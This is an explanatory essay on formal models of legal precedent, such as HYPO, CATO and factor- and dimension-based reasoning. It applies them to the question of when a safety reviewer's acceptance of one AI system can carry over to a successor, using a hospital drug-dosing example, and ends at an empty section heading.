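# Legal models of precedent and the question of when one system's safety approval carries over to another

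## Precedent in law and in safety review

A precedent is a decided case that constrains how courts decide later ones. Courts in England, the United States and other common law countries, where judges' decisions make up much of the law, routinely reason from precedents. Since the 1980s, researchers in artificial intelligence and law have built formal models of this reasoning. The models define exactly what makes two cases "relevantly similar", a term lawyers usually leave imprecise. Safety reviewers could also use an exact definition when they have accepted one system as safe enough for some use and a developer asks them to extend that finding to a new system that resembles it.

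Suppose a hospital runs a language model that answers staff questions about drug doses. A reviewer approved the model after examining the developer's evidence. A year later, the developer offers the hospital a successor with the same interface and a better score on the dosing tests. The developer retrained it on more data, and it can now also place orders with the pharmacy. The developer writes that the two systems are similar and that a second full review would waste everyone's time. That may well be true, but the claim of similarity alone gives the reviewer nothing to check.

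### Why resemblance settles nothing

Any two things are alike in some respects. The philosopher W. V. Quine (1969) argued that counting shared properties doesn't settle whether one thing is more like a second than a third, because we must first decide what counts as a property. If every collection of things counts as a property that its members share, every pair shares the same number of properties.

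Given a gun, a knife and a teaspoon, two collections contain both the gun and the knife, namely {gun, knife} and {gun, knife, teaspoon}. Two collections also contain both the knife and the teaspoon. In general, every pair out of $n$ objects shares exactly $2^{n-2}$ collections, because each of the other $n-2$ objects can be either included or left out. If similarity is measured by counting shared collections, every pair of objects is therefore equally similar.

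To get a useful answer, someone has to discard most of those collections and say which properties matter for the question at hand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* gives the example of knives, which are analogous to guns if the issue is weapons and to teaspoons if the issue is cutlery. The same applies to the hospital's two models. If the issue is bad dosing advice, the retraining and the test scores matter a good deal and the link to the pharmacy hardly matters. If the issue is what happens when a model's mistake goes unnoticed, the pharmacy link may outweigh everything else. So the reviewer needs a list of the properties that bear on the issue and some idea of how much each one counts, and philosophers disagree about where such a list comes from.

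### What a precedent requires of a later court

Common law courts follow a doctrine called *stare decisis*, Latin for standing by things decided. In its modern form, the doctrine often obliges later courts to follow an earlier decision even if it was wrong. The obligation holds only where the facts of the two cases are "the same", but any two cases differ at least in time or place. "The same" therefore has to mean the same in all relevant respects, which raises the problem of the gun and the teaspoon again. Rissland, Ashley and Branting (2006), in *Case-based reasoning and law*, point out that the doctrine calls for similar decisions in similar cases without supplying any test of similarity, and that judgements of similarity can shift with the outcome somebody wants. This could also happen in safety review, where a developer who asks for an old acceptance to carry over wants a particular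 outcome.

The remaining terms can be explained with an example from the law of trusts that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry uses throughout. A trustee holds property for someone else's benefit and wrongfully gives it away. The beneficiary sues the recipient to get it back. Three facts help her: the recipient received trust property, received it in breach of trust, and paid nothing for it. Three facts help the recipient: the trustee had good title to the property, the trustee had the legal power to transfer it, and the recipient did not know of the breach. If the court finds for the beneficiary and rules that anyone who receives trust property in breach of trust, without paying, must restore it, that ruling is the *ratio decidendi*, the ground of the decision, which binds later courts. If the judges also speculate about a recipient who had paid a token sum, those remarks are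 *obiter dicta*, remarks in passing, which do not bind later courts.

Judges rarely label the ratio, so later readers have to work it out, and it is often hard to decide how general to make it. In one well-known case, a person fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that contained a decomposing snail. The court held the manufacturer liable, although no contract linked the two. One can read that, from narrowest to broadest, as a ruling about beverages, things people consume, articles for human use, or anything that can cause injury if negligently made. Sometimes the judgment does not settle which reading is right. The hospital's reviewer has the same trouble with the earlier acceptance. It seems to cover the successor if the reviewer reads it as a finding about models that answer dosing questions for this hospital. But the successor also places orders, so a finding about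 models that only advise trained staff would not cover it.

A later court whose case falls within the ratio can follow the precedent and decide the same way. It can also distinguish the precedent, which means declining to follow it by pointing to a difference that gives a reason to decide the new case otherwise. For example, a second recipient may also have paid nothing for trust property but has since put it up as security for a loan. The court may rule that a recipient who has relied on the gift to her own disadvantage can keep it. The common law puts two formal limits on distinguishing. The new, narrower ruling must retain every condition in the old ratio, and it must still support the old result. Some courts can also overrule a precedent, which means holding that it was wrongly decided and no longer binds. Far fewer courts have that power. The English Court of Appeal can distinguish the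 decisions of the country's highest court but cannot overrule them.

This freedom to distinguish is awkward for the view that a ratio is a rule. Rules exist so that people can treat a whole class of cases alike, yet here even a low court may make an exception to a high court's rule. The encyclopedia entry describes a different account, in which the first court weighed the reasons on each side and later courts must treat that weighing as correct. The second recipient's loan can reopen the question because the first court had no loan to weigh, but her good faith can't, because the first recipient also acted in good faith and lost. A trivial difference is not enough either. If the first case concerned a painting and the second a house, the court has to ask whether that difference gives a better reason against the earlier result than the earlier facts gave on their own. The formal models are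 closer to this account than to the view of ratios as rules. The account is also more useful to a reviewer, who can always find some difference between two systems, even if it is only the version number.

When a new case falls outside the ratio of a precedent, the precedent can still serve as an analogy. Analogies range from close to remote, and a court weighs them along with its other reasons but is not bound by them. Many claims that a new system resembles an accepted one may be analogies in this sense, even when developers present them as decisive.

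### The safety case and the reviewer's task

The safety case is the closest equivalent in safety review to a court's written judgment. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. According to Feakins, Habli and Morgan's *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), safety cases were formally introduced in the British nuclear industry in 1965. Healthcare, high-rise building and car makers that use machine learning have since adopted them. Interest in safety cases for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) has grown since 2024, when the UK's AI Security Institute made them a research agenda. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include them in their safety frameworks.

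The reviewer reads the argument, checks that the evidence supports it, and accepts or refuses the system for the use in question. When someone asks to carry an acceptance over, the accepted system becomes the precedent system and the new one corresponds to the new case. Each acceptance is for a particular use, so the acceptance of the hospital's model does not cover ordering from the pharmacy, which is a new use. Acceptance also rests on an argument with identifiable steps. One step may have been that a pharmacist reads every answer before anyone acts on it. If the successor sends orders straight through, that step fails, however alike the two models are otherwise. Such a step is roughly equivalent to a ratio because it is part of the ground on which the reviewer accepted the first system.

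How much a later reviewer can rely on an earlier approval depends on how well the developer built the first safety case. Feakins and colleagues think much of the current work on AI safety cases falls short because it tends to justify release on the ground that the developer tested the finished system and found nothing bad. Aircraft engineers also run tests, such as checking what a birdstrike does to a propeller, but the tests are one part of an argument that covers the whole of development. The paper supports this criticism of method by comparing AI safety cases with established practice, and doesn't count failures that better safety cases would have prevented. The criticism still matters for precedent because, if a sound safety case rests partly on how the developer built and trained a system, two models with matching test scores can differ in the respects that the first acceptance should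 have depended on.

Feakins and colleagues also warn against "paper safety", in which the safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a conclusion. Carrying acceptances over by resemblance can easily lead to this, since the new system's file can inherit the old conclusion without anyone looking again for hazards. The alternative, reviewing every successor from scratch, takes up reviewers' time with questions they have already answered. Unlike the facts of a decided case, a system keeps changing after its acceptance, which is why the assurance tradition has engineers maintain the safety case until they retire the system. A reviewer who compares a new system with a precedent system has to know which version of the older one was accepted.

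### From rules to cases in AI and law

The first programs in AI and law mostly reasoned with rules, but rules contain terms that no further rule defines. In the 1980s Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues at Imperial College London wrote part of the British Nationality Act as a logic program. They reported, among other difficulties, that legal terms are open-textured, meaning that a general term does not settle in advance how it applies to every concrete situation. Rissland, Ashley and Loui, in *AI and Law*, a short history of the field, single out Anne Gardner's 1984 Stanford dissertation, which addressed this problem directly. When no rule defines a term, lawyers look at examples. Gardner's program for contract law did the same, although its examples were typical fact patterns and not real decisions. Safety standards also contain undefined terms. "Acceptably safe" is very open-textured,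 and a reviewer who has to apply it to a particular system will naturally look at what earlier reviewers accepted.

HYPO was the first of these programs to reason from actual precedents. Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley first reported on it in 1984 and presented it at the field's first international conference in 1987, and Ashley developed it fully in his 1988 dissertation. HYPO generated arguments for both sides of trade secret disputes by comparing cases along dimensions, which are features with a range of values. In the 1990s Vincent Aleven and Ashley built CATO to teach law students the same kind of argument. CATO describes cases by factors, which are features that are either present or absent, and links them to the more abstract legal concerns behind them. In their survey of case-based reasoning, Rissland and colleagues report a controlled experiment in which CATO taught the basic skills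 as effectively as an accomplished human instructor. This result supports CATO as a model of how lawyers argue, but the experiment did not test whether the arguments lead to correct decisions.

HYPO and CATO produce arguments that a lawyer could make, and the other side can usually answer them. The philosopher John Horty, in papers from 2004 onwards, asked when earlier decisions leave a court no choice. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) credits him with the two best-known answers, the result model and the reason model, and builds on them. Horty (2025) is a book on how precedents can constrain later courts and still leave them room to develop the law.

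Researchers now also use the older programs to study language models. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025) uses CATO's account of how lawyers identify distinctions and judge their significance to test how well language models do the same. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (2026) looks inside the models for signals that correspond to CATO's factors. These factors are fine-grained. For example, one concerns whether a competitor could have discovered the information by reverse engineering, and another concerns whether the defendant did so. People defined the factors by hand, as they did for all the early systems, and in doing so supplied much of the information about relevance that HYPO and CATO use.

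Applying this work to safety review therefore raises two questions. The first is how the models define relevant similarity. The second is whether that definition also suits safety review, since a court's decision helps make the law what it is, but a reviewer's acceptance does not help make a system safe.

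## Describing cases by factors and dimensions

Before anyone can use these models to compare two cases, someone has to describe both in a vocabulary that leaves out almost all their details. In *HYPO'S Legacy*, the computer scientist Bench-Capon recalls a line of cases in which a scaffold, an elevator, a coffee urn and a bottle of aerated water all counted as relevantly similar to a car, because each was dangerous in a way nobody could see by looking. HYPO and CATO describe cases at roughly that level of abstraction, well above particular objects such as urns and elevators.

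### Six factors from trade secrets law

Both programs deal with American trade secrets law, in which a plaintiff must show that the information was valuable, that the plaintiff made reasonable efforts to keep it secret, and that the defendant misappropriated it. Misappropriation means either using the information while knowing it was confidential or obtaining it by dubious means such as bribery. Defendants usually reply that the information was available legitimately or that they developed it themselves. CATO describes these disputes with 26 factors, 13 for each side. Prakken uses six of them in *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint*.

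| Symbol | Factor | Favours | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_1$ | deceived | plaintiff | The defendant got the secret by deceiving the plaintiff |
| $\pi_2$ | bribed | plaintiff | The defendant bribed one of the plaintiff's employees |
| $\pi_3$ | security measures | plaintiff | The plaintiff took measures to keep the secret |
| $\delta_1$ | obtainable elsewhere | defendant | Other sources could supply the information |
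| $\delta_2$ | reverse-engineerable | defendant | Someone could work the secret out from the product |
| $\delta_3$ | disclosed to outsiders | defendant | The plaintiff voluntarily told outsiders |

A *factor* is a legally relevant pattern of fact that is either present in a case or absent from it. When present, it favours one side, which is called the factor's *direction*. A *fact situation* $F$ is any set of factors. Its subset $F^{\pi}$ contains the factors that favour the plaintiff, and $F^{\delta}$ contains those that favour the defendant. The letter $s$ stands for either side, and $\bar{s}$ for its opponent.

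A *case* $c$ is a fact situation together with an outcome. The notation sorts the factors by who won:

$$c = (pro(c),\ con(c),\ outcome(c))$$

Here $pro(c)$ contains the factors that favour the winner and $con(c)$ those that favour the loser. Prakken's example has two precedents and one undecided fact situation:

- $c_1 = (\{\pi_1, \pi_3\}, \{\delta_1, \delta_3\}, \pi)$. The defendant deceived a plaintiff who had taken security measures. The information was obtainable elsewhere and the plaintiff had disclosed it. The plaintiff won.
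- $c_2 = (\{\delta_1, \delta_3\}, \{\pi_2\}, \delta)$. The defendant bribed an employee, but the information was obtainable elsewhere and the plaintiff had disclosed it. The defendant won, so $pro(c_2)$ holds the defendant's factors.
- $F_1 = \{\pi_2, \pi_3, \delta_2, \delta_3\}$. The defendant bribed an employee of a plaintiff who had taken security measures. The product is reverse-engineerable and the plaintiff had disclosed the secret.

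Six factors allow $2^6 = 64$ different fact situations. Two disputes with the same set of factors are identical in the model, even though a lawyer might notice other differences between them.

### Facts, rules and weights

A factor is more abstract than a fact. If one company keeps its specifications on a shared drive with no access controls, and another takes no steps to limit which employees can watch a process, CATO describes both with the same factor, "no security measures". HYPO took the facts as input and worked out which features applied. With CATO, a human analyst reads the facts and enters only the factors, so comparing two cases is mechanical, but choosing the factors takes considerable judgement.

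Factors also differ from the conditions of a legal rule. When a rule's conditions hold, its conclusion ordinarily follows. A factor is only a reason for one side, and the other side's reasons may defeat it. In $c_2$, for example, the defendant won despite having bribed an employee.

The definition of a factor does not include a numerical weight, and one would be hard to derive from real decisions. *The Role of Intermediate Factors in Explaining Precedential Constraint* (Bench-Capon, 2023) compares two trade secrets cases on whether the information was valuable. In *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery*, a dispute over a drink recipe, the plaintiff had taken security measures and won, even though others could have reverse-engineered the recipe. In *MBL v. Diekman*, the plaintiff had also taken security measures, but competitors already knew the information, and the defendant won. We can infer that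 security measures outweighed the bare possibility of reverse engineering and that competitors' knowledge outweighed security measures, but not by how much. CATO does mark some factors as weak and others as strong, and one of its successors has "knock-out" factors that resist most counter-arguments, but these labels are not numerical and are not added up.

The hospital's reviewer could treat "a pharmacist reads every answer" as a factor in favour of acceptance without treating it as sufficient, and without having to say how many bad test results it would offset.

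### Dimensions

Some of what matters in law comes in degrees. In *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions*, Bench-Capon (2021) points to the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law. Its criteria for a trade secret include the *extent* to which outsiders know the information, the *extent* of the measures that guard it and the *ease or difficulty* of acquiring it properly. A factor is either present or absent, so it can't record these differences in degree.

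A *dimension* is a triple $d = (V, \leq_{\pi}, \leq_{\delta})$, where $V$ is a set of values and the two orderings rank those values for the plaintiff and the defendant. $v \leq_{\pi} v'$ means that $v'$ is at least as good for the plaintiff as $v$. The defendant's ordering is the reverse, so $v \leq_{\pi} v'$ holds exactly when $v' \leq_{\delta} v$. The orderings can be partial, so some pairs of values may not be comparable. A dimension specifies which side a change in value favours, but not which side a single value favours. For example, more disclosures are better for the defendant, but the definition doesn't determine which side ten disclosures favour.

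A fact situation now consists of value assignments. Each assignment is a pair $(d, v)$ of a dimension and its value, and $v(d, c)$ is the value of dimension $d$ in case $c$. Prakken turns two of the six factors, security measures and disclosure, into dimensions. Security measures has four levels, simplified from HYPO's eight: minimal measures, controlled access to the premises, restricted entry for visitors, and restricted entry for employees. The value of disclosure is a number.

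| | Security measures | Disclosures to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| $c_1$ (plaintiff won) | entry by visitors restricted | 10 |
| $c_2$ (defendant won) | minimal | 5 |
| $F_1$ (undecided) | access to premises controlled | 20 |

The undecided case falls between the two precedents on security measures, but on disclosure it is worse for the plaintiff than either. The description by factors does not show this difference in disclosure, because all three cases have the factor "disclosed to outsiders".

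Each dimension orders its own values but doesn't determine how they weigh against those of other dimensions. Bench-Capon's 1999 paper *Some Observations on Modelling Case Based Reasoning With Formal Argument Models* shows this with the question of whether someone who went abroad for a time has changed fiscal domicile, the country where they are liable for tax. A longer stay favours change, but there is no common-sense way to rank a 12-month stay plus some further factor for change against a 20-month stay without that factor. Only decisions can settle the ranking, and until they do the two situations are not comparable.

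Prakken's formal model also assumes that every case has a value on every dimension. He calls this a genuine limitation, and HYPO didn't make the same assumption. HYPO rarely made full use of dimensions. By Bench-Capon's count, only three of its thirteen dimensions had a real range of values: competitive advantage, disclosures and security measures.

### Absent, or merely unknown?

The list for $c_1$ does not include bribery, which could mean that the defendant bribed nobody or that nobody looked into it. Even if we know there was no bribe, we still have to ask whether that helps the defendant.

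According to Bench-Capon, the absence of a factor rarely counts in the opponent's favour. Where it does, CATO has a second factor that favours the other side, and he finds only one such pair, "security measures" and "no security measures". A case can contain neither, because a plaintiff may have taken some measures but too few for "security measures" to apply. For similar reasons, Prakken declines to treat a factor as just a dimension with the values 0 and 1. A case without a bribe is weaker for the plaintiff than a case with one, but the absence of a bribe does not favour the defendant.

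The *closed-world assumption* treats whatever a description omits as false. For example, if the factor "bribed" is missing from a case, we add "not bribed" on the defendant's side. Prakken reports two views on when to do this. Horty suggested deciding separately for each factor, and Aleven had already drawn up a list of that kind for CATO. For programs like HYPO and CATO, Rissland and Ashley would add a negated factor only if someone can find a case in which judges said that the factor's absence favours the other side. Their stricter test seems better, since it ties each addition to something a court held.

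Treating the absence of a factor for one side as a factor for the other can change results in the reason model of precedent, but not in the result model. Suppose a court found for a plaintiff who had taken security measures and whom the defendant had deceived, and gave only the deception as its reason. A second plaintiff was also deceived but took no measures, and no factor favors the defendant. In the reason model, the court's stated reason binds later courts, so the second plaintiff wins. But if we enter "no security measures" as a factor for the defendant, the new case contains a factor the first court never weighed, and the later court is free to distinguish it. In the result model, a precedent binds only cases that are at least as strong for the plaintiff on every factor. The missing measures already make the second case weaker, so the extra entry changes nothing.

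Prakken proves this in general and concludes that the result model can't distinguish "there were no disclosures" from "there is no information about disclosures". Safety files contain the same ambiguity. If the hospital's file lists no harmful dosing answers, either the AI model gave none or nobody kept a log. A reviewer who wants to use the file as a precedent should record "known to be absent" and "not known" as different entries.

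### Who decides which way a value points

Suppose a taxpayer spent 30 months abroad, earned 60 per cent of her income there, and was held to have changed domicile. Was the 60 per cent a reason for that result, or a reason against it that the long stay outweighed? Prakken thinks there is often no general answer. The ordering of the percentages is much less controversial, since 70 per cent would have favoured change more than 60 per cent did.

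Context can move the line in other ways. Bench-Capon gives the example of the British state pension, for which men and women then qualified at different ages. He also mentions an example by Prakken and Giovanni Sartor in which two factors favour one side when either occurs alone and the other side when both occur together. HYPO and CATO exclude such reversals by assumption, since in both programs another factor for the plaintiff always strengthens the plaintiff's case. The assumption is easy to miss because a factor is defined as favouring the same side in every case.

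In CATO, the analyst decides which side each factor favours before any argument begins. Bench-Capon notes that the parties therefore cannot argue about where a dimension stops favouring the plaintiff, as they could in HYPO. Prakken reports that Rissland and Ashley say the judge in the case should decide the direction of a value, not the person who builds the program. That seems right wherever the parties might contest the direction. For the hospital, 94 per cent on the dosing tests is better than 92, but whether 94 per cent is a reason to accept the successor may depend on whether a pharmacist still reads the answers. A developer who enters it as a favourable factor has already answered part of the question the reviewer is supposed to decide.

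### Does a dimension need a switching point?

Rigoni's 2018 model, which Prakken sets out in full, fixes the sides in advance. Each dimension gets a set $Pro(d)$ of values that favour one outcome and a set $Con(d)$ of values that favour the other. Whatever lies between them is the *switching point*:

$$S(d) = V \setminus (Pro(d) \cup Con(d))$$

Despite its name, the switching point can be a range of neutral values. In Prakken's version of the tax example, a stay of 18 months or more favours change and a stay of 6 months or less favours no change, so the switching point runs from 7 to 17 months. For income the limits are 60 and 30 per cent, so it runs from 31 to 59 per cent. The switching point can also be empty, as when giving up one's house favours change and keeping it favours no change, with nothing in between.

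Some dimensions only ever favour one side. *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* (2022) treats disclosure as a dimension that can favour only the defendant. With few disclosures, no factor applies. Past a certain number, "disclosed to outsiders" applies, and once the information is in the public domain, a stronger factor for the defendant replaces it. Rigoni's definition also allows this if we leave one of the two sets empty.

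Switching points are attractive because they turn dimensions back into ordinary factors, so everything that works for factors also works for them. But someone has to know the cut-offs for every dimension, in general and in advance. American law on searching cars without a warrant shows how hard that can be. Bench-Capon describes what happens if we line up the precedents along one dimension, urgency. The police always need a warrant at one end, where the thing to search can't move, and never need one at the other, where a car is travelling on a highway. In the middle the outcomes are mixed, because they also depend on how much privacy the person could expect. So there may be no fact about which side a middling degree of urgency favours by itself.

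Prakken's alternative drops the cut-offs and keeps only the ordering. This is easier to apply but loses some distinctions. Suppose the court in the case with 30 months abroad and 60 per cent of income earned there ruled that 12 months abroad is enough for a change of domicile. A second taxpayer spent 24 months abroad and earned 50 per cent of her income there. With the ordering alone, the ruling settles her case because it is based only on time abroad, even though her case for change is weaker than the first taxpayer's on both dimensions. With a cut-off that makes any share below 60 per cent a reason against change, the court has grounds to distinguish her case. Horty's revised model falls between these two approaches. It takes a reference value from each decision, such as "at least as favourable as 12 months", and needs no general cut-off. Prakken objects that the reference value often can't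 be found in the decision, though he grants that only realistic applications would show which approach is easier to use.

A dimension must therefore have an ordering. A switching point is a further claim about the law or about safety, and it needs its own support from a decision or a standard. Without that support, it is safer not to assign the value to either side.

### How reliably people and language models assign factors

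All of these comparisons assume that two careful readers would find the same factors in the same text. Bench-Capon would use dimensions only to decide which factors apply, and would then compare cases by factors alone. The comparison then depends more on how the analyst reads the text, and there is limited evidence on whether readers agree.

*Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* reports the highest agreement figure, 98.6 per cent. The researchers had one language model write passages of two to four sentences, each meant to express one CATO factor. A second model labelled every passage against all 26 factor definitions, and a third settled disagreements. In a human audit of 220 passages, with the models' labels hidden, the human judgement matched the label on 217. But the researchers had kept only passages in which the labelling confirmed the intended factor, which presumably removed many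 of the hard ones. Real opinions are longer, mix several factors and contain disputed facts. The researchers left agreement among several experts to a further study.

The same researchers trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of three small open models to separate passages with a given factor from passages without it. The classifiers scored at least 0.998 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier that used only words and pairs of neighbouring words did nearly as well, so the result can't show whether the models pick up the legal criterion or just the vocabulary that tends to go with it. In the smallest model, one internal feature was the best single predictor of both "could be reverse-engineered" and "was reverse-engineered", which CATO treats as separate factors. They propose a better test, using passages that change the legal facts but not the wording,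 for example by having someone other than the plaintiff take the security measures.

*The Judge Variable* (2025) gives a sense of how much people disagree when reading real judgments, although it doesn't measure factors. Third-year law students read French custody rulings and recorded the outcome, which the researchers regard as objective. The students' agreement was 0.89 on appeal rulings but only 0.64 on trial rulings, measured by kappa, which corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1. The researchers attribute the gap to the drafting of the trial judgments, which mix facts, reasoning and opinion in one narrative. If readers can disagree that much about who got custody, they may well disagree more about whether security measures were adequate.

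*From Judgments to Issues* (2026) had two annotators list the legal issues in the same 20 judgments. Their lists matched with an F-score of 88.1 per cent, a measure that penalises both missed and surplus items. One annotator found 47 issues and the other 37. If the score pools all the issues and pairs them one to one, there were 37 matches, so the first annotator found everything the second did and ten more issues. The language model in the study listed only 30. Such omissions add to the problem of absent factors, because the finished description does not show whether the case lacks a factor or the reader overlooked it.

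In *Using LLMs to Discover Legal Factors*, Gray, Savelka and colleagues (2024) used factor labels to predict whether courts had found police suspicion reasonable in cases where motorists were stopped on suspicion of drug trafficking. They compared an expert's labels with labels that language models assigned from the same list of factors. On a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect, their better predictor scored 0.66 with the expert's labels, 0.61 with those of a Llama 3 model and 0.41 with those of GPT-4o. Newer systems have long since overtaken both models. Only about 35 of the 174 cases were used for testing, so the gap between 0.66 and 0.61 could easily be noise. Similar scores also don't guarantee similar labels, since two sets of labels can contain different errors and predict equally well.

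A person and a model can also share the work. *Are manual annotations necessary for statutory interpretations retrieval?* (2025) describes an earlier experiment by Gray's group in which GPT-3.5 suggested factor labels for sentences from drug-stop opinions and experts then corrected them. The suggestions saved time without harming the result, and the experts didn't rely on them completely. Experts working this way probably catch wrong labels more easily than missing ones, because they are less likely to look for a factor that the model didn't suggest.

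## How HYPO and CATO tell relevant differences from irrelevant ones

Once someone has described two disputes by their factors, a program can instantly list the differences between them. There are nearly always some, but many don't matter. *Distinguishing* (Ashley, 1987) describes a distinction as a factual difference tied to a justification for treating two cases differently. HYPO decides whether a difference qualifies by looking at which side it helps. CATO also considers whether something else in the two cases makes up for it.

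### Finding the precedents that are most on point

HYPO has a case base of 33 trade secrets disputes. To analyse a new one, it first checks the prerequisites of each dimension, which are the facts that must hold for the dimension to apply. For example, the dimension for disclosures applies only if the plaintiff told outsiders something confidential. Usually four or five of the 13 dimensions apply. *Compare and Contrast* (Ashley and Rissland, 1987) calls the resulting list the case-analysis record.

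HYPO then retrieves every precedent that shares at least one dimension with the new case and sorts these precedents by how *on point* they are. Let $F$ be the features of the new case and $F_c$ those of a precedent $c$. Then $c$ is more on point than another precedent $c'$ if

$$F_{c'} \cap F \subsetneq F_c \cap F$$

This means $c$ shares everything with the new case that $c'$ does, and something more. The *claim lattice* is a diagram of this ordering, with the new case at the top, the most on-point precedents directly below it, and less on-point precedents further down.

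A precedent can share more dimensions with the current case than another precedent does without being more on point. Bench-Capon illustrates this with *USM v. Marson*, a dispute about the manufacture of blind rivets. *Space Aero v. Darling* shares three dimensions with it, and *Automated Systems* shares two. But the two are not a subset of the three, so neither precedent is more on point. This seems right, because ranking them by number would assume that every dimension matters equally, and nobody has shown that.

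In the six-factor example from the previous section, the undecided case $F_1$ shares security measures and disclosure with $c_1$, which the plaintiff won, and bribery and disclosure with $c_2$, which the defendant won. Neither set of shared factors contains the other, so both precedents are most on point and each side has one to cite.

On-pointness does not account for differences between the cases. The most on-point precedent can still differ from the new case in a way that should change the result, so HYPO lets the other side respond.

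### Citing a precedent and distinguishing it

HYPO sets out an argument in three steps, or "plies": one side cites a precedent, the other side responds, and the first side rebuts the response. If the plaintiff in $F_1$ goes first and cites $c_1$, the plaintiff points to both shared factors, even the disclosures, which favour the defendant. Roth (2003) explains in *Case-based reasoning in the law* that a shared weakness is a relevant similarity because the precedent shows that a plaintiff can win in spite of it.

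The defendant now looks for distinctions. $F_1$ and $c_1$ differ in four ways, but only two of them are any use to the defendant:

| | Only in the precedent $c_1$ | Only in the new case $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| **Favours the plaintiff, who won $c_1$** | deceived: a distinction | bribed: not a distinction |
| **Favours the defendant, who lost $c_1$** | obtainable elsewhere: not a distinction | reverse-engineerable: a distinction |

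Unlike the first plaintiff, the new one can't show deception and has a product that others could reverse-engineer. Both differences make the new case weaker for the plaintiff than $c_1$. The other two differences make it stronger, so it would be absurd for the defendant to argue that $c_1$ doesn't apply because it involved no bribery.

In the notation of the previous section, if side $s$ won the precedent $c$, the distinctions between $c$ and a new fact situation $F$ are

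$$D(c, F) = (pro(c) \setminus F)\ \cup\ (F^{\bar{s}} \setminus con(c))$$

The first set contains the winner's factors that the new case lacks, and the second contains the loser's factors that the precedent lacked. Here $D(c_1, F_1) = \{\pi_1, \delta_2\}$. If $D(c, F)$ is empty, the new case is at least as strong for the winning side as the precedent was. Later models of forced decisions start from this fact, but HYPO does not treat the decision as forced. If two precedents are equally on point, it only ranks the one that nobody can distinguish as the better one to cite.

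Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2021) remark in *Precedential Constraint* that the defence would be wise not to mention the differences that help the plaintiff. The plaintiff can raise them in the third step, where the bribe will be useful.

With dimensions, the defendant can also distinguish a precedent on a feature that both cases share. The new plaintiff took weaker security measures and told more outsiders than the plaintiff in $c_1$ did. CATO would miss both distinctions because it uses only factors.

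The hospital's reviewer can sort differences in the same way. A pharmacist read every answer from the accepted model, but nobody will read the successor's answers before it places an order. This is a distinction because the successor lacks something that favoured acceptance. The new link to the pharmacy's ordering system is also a distinction because it adds a reason for concern. The successor's better test score favours acceptance, so it is no reason to treat the earlier acceptance as inapplicable. The version number favours neither side, so the reviewer leaves it out of the comparison.

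### Counterexamples and rebuttal

The defendant can also respond with a counterexample, a precedent that came out the other way. The strongest kind is a *trumping* counterexample, which is more on point than the plaintiff's precedent. In Roth's illustration, the plaintiff cites a precedent that shares two factors with the new case: the defendant gained a competitive advantage, and the information was only about customers and business methods. The defendant answers with a case in which the claim failed. That case shares both of these factors with the new one, as well as a third, that the defendant had developed the product privately.

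Sometimes neither side has a trumping counterexample. In the six-factor example, the defendant can cite $c_2$, but it is on a different branch of the lattice from $c_1$. Bench-Capon counts precedents on different branches as equally on point for this purpose. Roth's stricter definition requires them to share exactly the same factors with the new case. Under either definition, the defendant can use $c_2$ to answer $c_1$ but not to trump it.

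HYPO also searches for *boundary* counterexamples, in which one side had an extremely favourable value on some dimension and lost anyway. For example, if a defendant saved years of development time and still won, the plaintiff in a new case can't treat a large competitive advantage as decisive.

In the third step, the plaintiff can answer by distinguishing $c_2$ with the same formula, now with the defendant as the earlier winner. This gives $D(c_2, F_1) = \{\delta_1, \pi_3\}$, because the information was obtainable elsewhere in $c_2$ but not in the new case, and the new plaintiff took security measures. The plaintiff can also stress any respect in which the new case is stronger than a precedent that a plaintiff won.

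The plaintiff can also answer by showing that a weakness isn't fatal. This requires a precedent that a plaintiff won despite being as weak or weaker on the same dimension. The plaintiff in $c_1$ won after telling only 10 outsiders, so $c_1$ doesn't help the new plaintiff, who told 20. But the plaintiff in $c_2$ told only 5 and lost, so the number of disclosures can't by itself explain the outcomes of $c_1$ and $c_2$.

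### Probing a position with hypothetical cases

The name HYPO comes from Rissland's earlier work on hypotheticals. If a new case falls between precedents with different outcomes, a lawyer can change one feature at a time and ask whether the result should change too. According to Roth, HYPO does this in two ways.

HYPO can vary the facts of a case along a dimension that already applies. If the plaintiff in $F_1$ had told 10 outsiders, as in $c_1$, rather than 20, and the defendant would still refuse to follow $c_1$, the extra disclosures aren't the real objection. If the plaintiff would still claim a trade secret after telling 2,000 outsiders, the plaintiff's position is probably too broad.

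HYPO can also add a *near-miss* dimension, for which the case meets every prerequisite except the one that supplies its value. For example, the file may show that the defendant used the plaintiff's information but not how much time or money that saved. HYPO can fill in different amounts to show which arguments each makes available. The reviewer could do the same with a missing fact about the successor, such as how many orders a pharmacist would have time to check each hour, before deciding whether to ask the developer for it.

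These hypotheticals are meant to draw out people's judgements about where the line belongs, and HYPO does not decide them. Bench-Capon thinks the finished program used the idea less than one might have hoped.

### CATO's factor hierarchy

So far, a distinction is any difference that hurts the side citing the precedent, so a defendant can often find one. CATO teaches students which differences they can use as distinctions, which distinctions the other side can play down, and how to play them down.

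CATO's factor hierarchy links its 26 factors to more abstract concerns, and these to five legal issues, such as whether the information was a trade secret. For example, taking security measures is evidence that the plaintiff made reasonable efforts to keep the secret. *Reasoning Symbolically About Partially Matched Cases* (Ashley and Aleven, 1997) says the hierarchy provides information about how significant similarities and differences are, given the purposes of the law.

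The links represent reasons for or against the more abstract concern, and each is either strong or weak. They do not mean that one thing is a kind of another. Security measures are weak evidence of "efforts to maintain secrecy", while an agreement in which the plaintiff waives confidentiality is strong evidence against such efforts. When both are present, the strong link *blocks* the weak one, and the security measures no longer count as support for that concern.

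This rule doesn't settle every conflict. In Bench-Capon's example, a defendant deceived the plaintiff but also reverse-engineered the product. Whether that amounts to "questionable means" may depend on the particular facts rather than on a general rule.

### Playing down and emphasising the same distinction

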